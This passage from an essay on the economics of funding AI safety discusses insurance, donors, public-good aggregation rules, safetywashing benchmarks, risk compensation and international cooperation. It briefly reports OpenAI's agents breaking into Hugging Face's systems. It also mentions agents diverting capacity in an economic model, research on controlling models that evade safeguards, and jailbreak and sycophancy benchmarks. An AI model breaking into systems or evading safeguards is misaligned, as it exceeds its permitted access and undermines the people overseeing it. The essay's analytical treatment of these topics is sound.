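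A charge on AI capacity can also do harm. Pinter gives an example in which one sector makes software, another makes consumer devices, and both use AI agents. Expanding AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the software agents back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity therefore makes people better off in one sector and worse off in the other. Pinter also finds that spending more on verification, meaning checks that discourage agents from diverting capacity, may not help by itself. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. Moving money from AI capacity into verification can help because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful output. A donor who only adds money for verification does not limit the growth of capacity, and so may achieve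 less than expected.

Mandatory insurance would make developers pay premiums before a disaster instead of a fine after it. An insurer can charge riskier developers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them and pay for safety research. Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies often exclude. The insurer would specialize in AI and ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. If one insurer covered all the large developers, it would have a reason to fund research that makes any of them safer, since it would pay for an accident at any of them. But developers who own their insurer may resist strict inspections.

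Trout's earlier work treated the main problem as companies too poor to pay for the damage they cause. After looking at the finances of leading developers, Trout concluded that competition and the spread of research to rivals could matter as much or more. Rising company values have since strengthened that conclusion. Trout's test case, a $20 billion claim, equaled a third of Anthropic's value at the time but little more than 1 percent of its value when it went public. But no insurer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that reached everyone, so the case for paying for prevention is strongest there. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

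### Who pays now

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, advises the foundation. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the figure for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. How much donors should give to AI safety depends on what another dollar would achieve in each field, which this comparison doesn't measure.

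Coefficient Giving has a more relevant argument about that extra dollar. By its own estimate, made in an appeal to donors, it can typically recommend grants to other donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of the advantage comes from who gives rather than how much they give. Good Ventures declines some promising projects, and a group that works on European policy benefits from having recognizably European donors.

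Governments and donors sometimes pay for different stages of the same work. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, a test of whether models can help with cyberattacks, which national AI safety institutes have adopted. It also supported early research at the nonprofit Redwood Research on keeping models under control even if they try to evade safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute now works on this too. Developers also pay for safety work. Anthropic told Bradley Olson that its own safety research would continue inside the company (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026).

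Donors could soon have far more money, because several of them own shares in AI companies. Reports of the amounts differ mainly because they use different share prices. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Pillai, in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, valued these shares at $48 billion. Bradley Olson valued them at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. At the November listing's $1.5 trillion, they are worth $75 billion. Pollard reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

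Most of this money is not set aside for AI safety. Anthropic's fund is meant for other kinds of giving, and the company names AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Pollard also cites an estimate that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. Existing donors also have other priorities. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would bring their commitments to global health programs to $4.5 billion over three years. Even 2 percent of the estimated $37 billion would give AI safety $740 million a year, near the top of the range for all philanthropic spending on it in 2024.

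The same wealth makes safety funding depend on the companies that safety groups examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving funds it. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies.

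Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Such a fall would cut Anthropic's 5 percent fund from $75 billion to $15 billion. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is plausible if slow progress caused the fall, but if a serious accident caused it, donors would lose money just when independent investigators were most needed. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the value of that gift still rises and falls with the company's.

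## What the classification does not settle

The case for outside funding assumes that safety is a total anyone can add to, so a unit of safety from a donor counts as much as one from a developer. Street lighting works this way, but many other public goods don't, and the tests for rivalry and excludability cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

### How contributions combine

An aggregation rule describes how contributions combine into the total supply of a good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains three rules using city walls. If everyone works on a single wall, its strength depends on the sum of their efforts. If each person builds one stretch, the enemy climbs over the lowest, so supply depends on the smallest effort (the weakest link). If each person builds a complete wall and only the highest matters, supply depends on the largest effort (the best shot).

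Take three contributors who give 2, 5 and 9 units:

| Rule | Supply | If the smallest contributor gives one more | If the largest contributor gives one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Goods that follow the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules are equally public, but they differ in who a donor can usefully fund. A donor who can pay for one more unit can give it to anyone under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the unit is wasted unless it goes to the smallest contributor, and under the best-shot rule, unless it goes to the largest.

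The rule also affects whether there is a shortfall. In the earlier example, three parties each valued the *q*-th unit at 6 − *q* and paid 3 per unit. They stopped at three units when five were efficient. Under the weakest-link rule, raising supply by one unit requires each party to buy one, which costs 9 in total. The third unit is worth 9 to the group and the fourth only 6, so three units are now efficient. The parties will buy three if each trusts the others to do the same. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical contributors. But if each expects the others to stop at one unit, nobody has a reason to buy a second, so these parties need assurance that the others will contribute more than they need a subsidy.

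A shortfall reappears if one party cares less than the others. If the third party values the *q*-th unit at only 4 − *q*, it stops after one unit, which limits everyone to one. A second unit would be worth 4 to each of the others and 2 to the third party, a total of 10, against a cost of 9. The other two could pay the third party 1 to buy it and still gain. A legal standard could have the same effect. For weakest-link goods, Varian recommends making anyone who falls below a set standard of care pay for the resulting failure. Under the sum rule, it is enough to charge whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost.

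With a best-shot good, it is often most efficient for one contributor to do all the work, which tempts everyone to wait for someone else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found, as theory predicts, the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule.

Blomquist and colleagues apply both rules to AI. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once one team had found it. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer can endanger everybody, even after a breakthrough, by ignoring it.

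The careless developer may well be one that is losing. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Paying a laggard to be careful could backfire by making it a stronger competitor. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals can be safer, depending on how the developers' risks combine.

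Governments can be weak links too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 30 percent of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The lack of such arrangements matters most in countries that build advanced models, although people can misuse a model anywhere.

Supporters of outside funding can accept all of this, since the rules help a donor decide where to give. But some public goods hardly need money. AI Impacts (2016) borrows the economist Scott Barrett's category of "mutual restraint", which covers goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. In Barrett's scheme these goods need no financing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce. AI Impacts includes in this category avoiding a race between governments to build superintelligent AI. It compares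 the technical problems of safety to asteroid defense, which one country might pay for out of self-interest.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare funding safety research with slowing capability research. Three developers race through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. A rule that limits the share of compute all three spend on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

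The model's inputs are assumptions, and Gan warns that the size of the effects depends on them. But the model shows how a large increase in safety spending could achieve less than an agreement that costs donors almost nothing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), is a different kind of agreement. Gan points out that it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

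### Safety work that makes models more capable

Some research makes a model both safer and more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues consider several kinds of safety work separable from advances in capability: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, transparency tools for auditors, and basic controls such as shutdown mechanisms. They consider other kinds entangled with those advances, including technical alignment research, evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, improvements in reliability, and scalable oversight (ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check). These lists are judgments, and the line between them is not always clear. They warn that interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, could enable riskier applications, but later give interpretability tools as an example of credibly separable work.

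In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This factor accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and served as a capability score. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

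| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
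| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation among the ordinary benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. For calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), one common score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy and another only 20.1 percent.

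A high correlation mainly suggests that a funder would be paying for something that will happen anyway. If truthfulness scores rise whenever developers build stronger models, the market is already supplying that improvement. The correlations don't show that research on truthfulness speeds up capability research, which would be a more serious problem. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important. Ren and colleagues also observed that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, a temptation that grows with the money on offer.

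The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, and the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues noted that this had already happened to one robustness test, which may have measured something distinct in early models but later became hard to tell apart from general performance. Developers have since begun reporting GPQA as a test of scientific reasoning, which fits its place in the table. Blomquist and colleagues cite the study as a reason for caution, because safetywashing could discredit appeals to fund safety as a public good. Ren and colleagues propose that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. That would help donors find work that developers are unlikely to do by accident, though it wouldn't show whether the work makes models more dangerous when others use them.

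### Safer technology and bolder rivals

Even research that adds nothing to a model's capabilities can raise the total risk if it makes developers willing to release more powerful systems. Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of a system, with a 5 percent chance of disaster, or a more powerful version, with a 20 percent chance, and chooses the cautious one. Then someone publishes a method that cuts the powerful version's risk to 12 percent, and the developer releases that version instead. The actual risk has risen from 5 to 12 percent. If the method had cut the risk to 3 percent, everyone would have been safer even with the switch.

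Economists call this response risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a model of states racing to deploy a technology that endangers them all. It finds that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, steps to make those technologies safer will reduce the danger less than expected or even increase it. States already using the riskiest version cannot offset the safety gain by switching to a riskier one. The model concerns rival states, so it is only suggestive about companies, which face customers and courts as well as competitors.

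*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more sweeping argument, using the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls farther. Similarly, safety measures make things worse if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and the measures only postpone the failure until the system is more powerful. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it depends mainly on failure being certain. The argument does not apply to a safety measure that can prevent the failure.

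Sharing knowledge can also be part of a bargain that makes rivals more careful. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard in a race agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, however, it works only for some gaps between leader and laggard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that joint research can reduce hostility between companies and give each a stake in the others' safety.

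In Gan's model, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule if every developer published its *capability* findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead by going faster, and each developer's research would also advance every other developer's models, so each would bear all the danger that its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Whether sharing makes rivals bolder or more careful therefore depends on what they share and what they expect in return.

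### Harm can be non-excludable too

A fraudster can get published weights as easily as a hospital that wants to protect its network, and the classification doesn't show whether releasing them does more good than harm.

Varian's paper includes a simple contest between a defender and an attacker that helps with this question. Each has a cost-benefit ratio, which is the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of success. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the attack goes ahead and the defender has to do everything possible to resist it. Suppose the defender's ratio is 0.2 and the attacker's is 0.3, so there is no attack. If free weights halve both ratios, to 0.1 and 0.15, there is still no attack, and defense costs less. But if the weights halve the defender's ratio and cut the attacker's by four fifths, to 0.06, the attack goes ahead.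 The weights are equally non-rival and non-excludable in both cases.

Whether a model helps defenders more than attackers can vary between models and between uses. A model that finds software flaws may help a company whose engineers can repair them more than it helps a criminal, but it may help the criminal more when the target is a small clinic that never installs updates. A network of many such organizations may be only as secure as its least secure member.

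Developers can publish something between their best model and nothing. *Position* (2025) proposes that the law require leading developers to release a small "analog" of each large model, trained to imitate it. Making the analog would take the developer one extra training run. Independent researchers could study it freely and develop safety methods that carry over to the original. This would supply much of the public good while giving misusers a weaker tool. It would work best for problems that appear in both small and large models. A danger that emerges only in very capable models would be missing from the analog, so researchers would still need supervised access to the original to study it.

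### Who bears the responsibility

Blomquist and colleagues, who broadly favor international cooperation, also raise political objections to calling safety a global public good. One is that the label may blur responsibility. People now tend to hold the leading developers and their host states responsible for AI safety, but those developers and states can use the label to present safety as a responsibility everyone shares.

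Classifying AI safety as a public good doesn't imply that companies shouldn't have to pay for it. Clean air is a public good, and governments still charge polluters. But an economic model, like a slogan, can influence politics even when the conclusion people draw from it is invalid. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national rules, which keep it clear who must do what. Nuclear safety developed this way, with the Three Mile Island accident leading to improvements in the United States before contributing to international standards.

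A further objection is that companies may do less safety research if they have to give away the results. For example, a method might cost 10 to develop and be worth 12 to its developer as a secret, but only 7 once rivals have it too. Sharing it would be worth 20 to everyone else. Left alone, the developer does the research and keeps it secret. If a law requires publication, the developer drops the project and no one gets the method. If a donor offers slightly more than 5 for publication, the developer does better by sharing. The objection is therefore good against compulsory sharing without payment, but much weaker against paying for results that become public.

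The last objection is about fairness between countries. A few countries build the most advanced models, while the risks reach everyone. Uniform safety rules could slow the adoption of AI in poorer countries that did little to create the danger and had little say in the rules. Blomquist and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. The UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a goal but have different duties. A similar principle could work for AI. When safety depends on the weakest link, rich countries also have a selfish reason to help pay for monitoring elsewhere, just as the two parties in the earlier example gained by paying the third.

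Blomquist and colleagues favor the framing, arguing that it gives rival states a reason to cooperate by showing that each has an interest in a result none is likely to reach alone. The framing has already helped scientists cooperate. Gardels describes the Venice statement as the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. The statement called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together.

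Governments have been harder to persuade. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (October 2026) reported that the US president had refused despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The policy institute Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically unworkable for both countries at present. The United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

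A narrower kind of cooperation may still be possible. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies shared protocols and verification research as suitable areas. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. If researchers found a way to do this without seeing a model's weights, they would remove one of the obstacles that Chatham House describes, though not Washington's reluctance to regulate.
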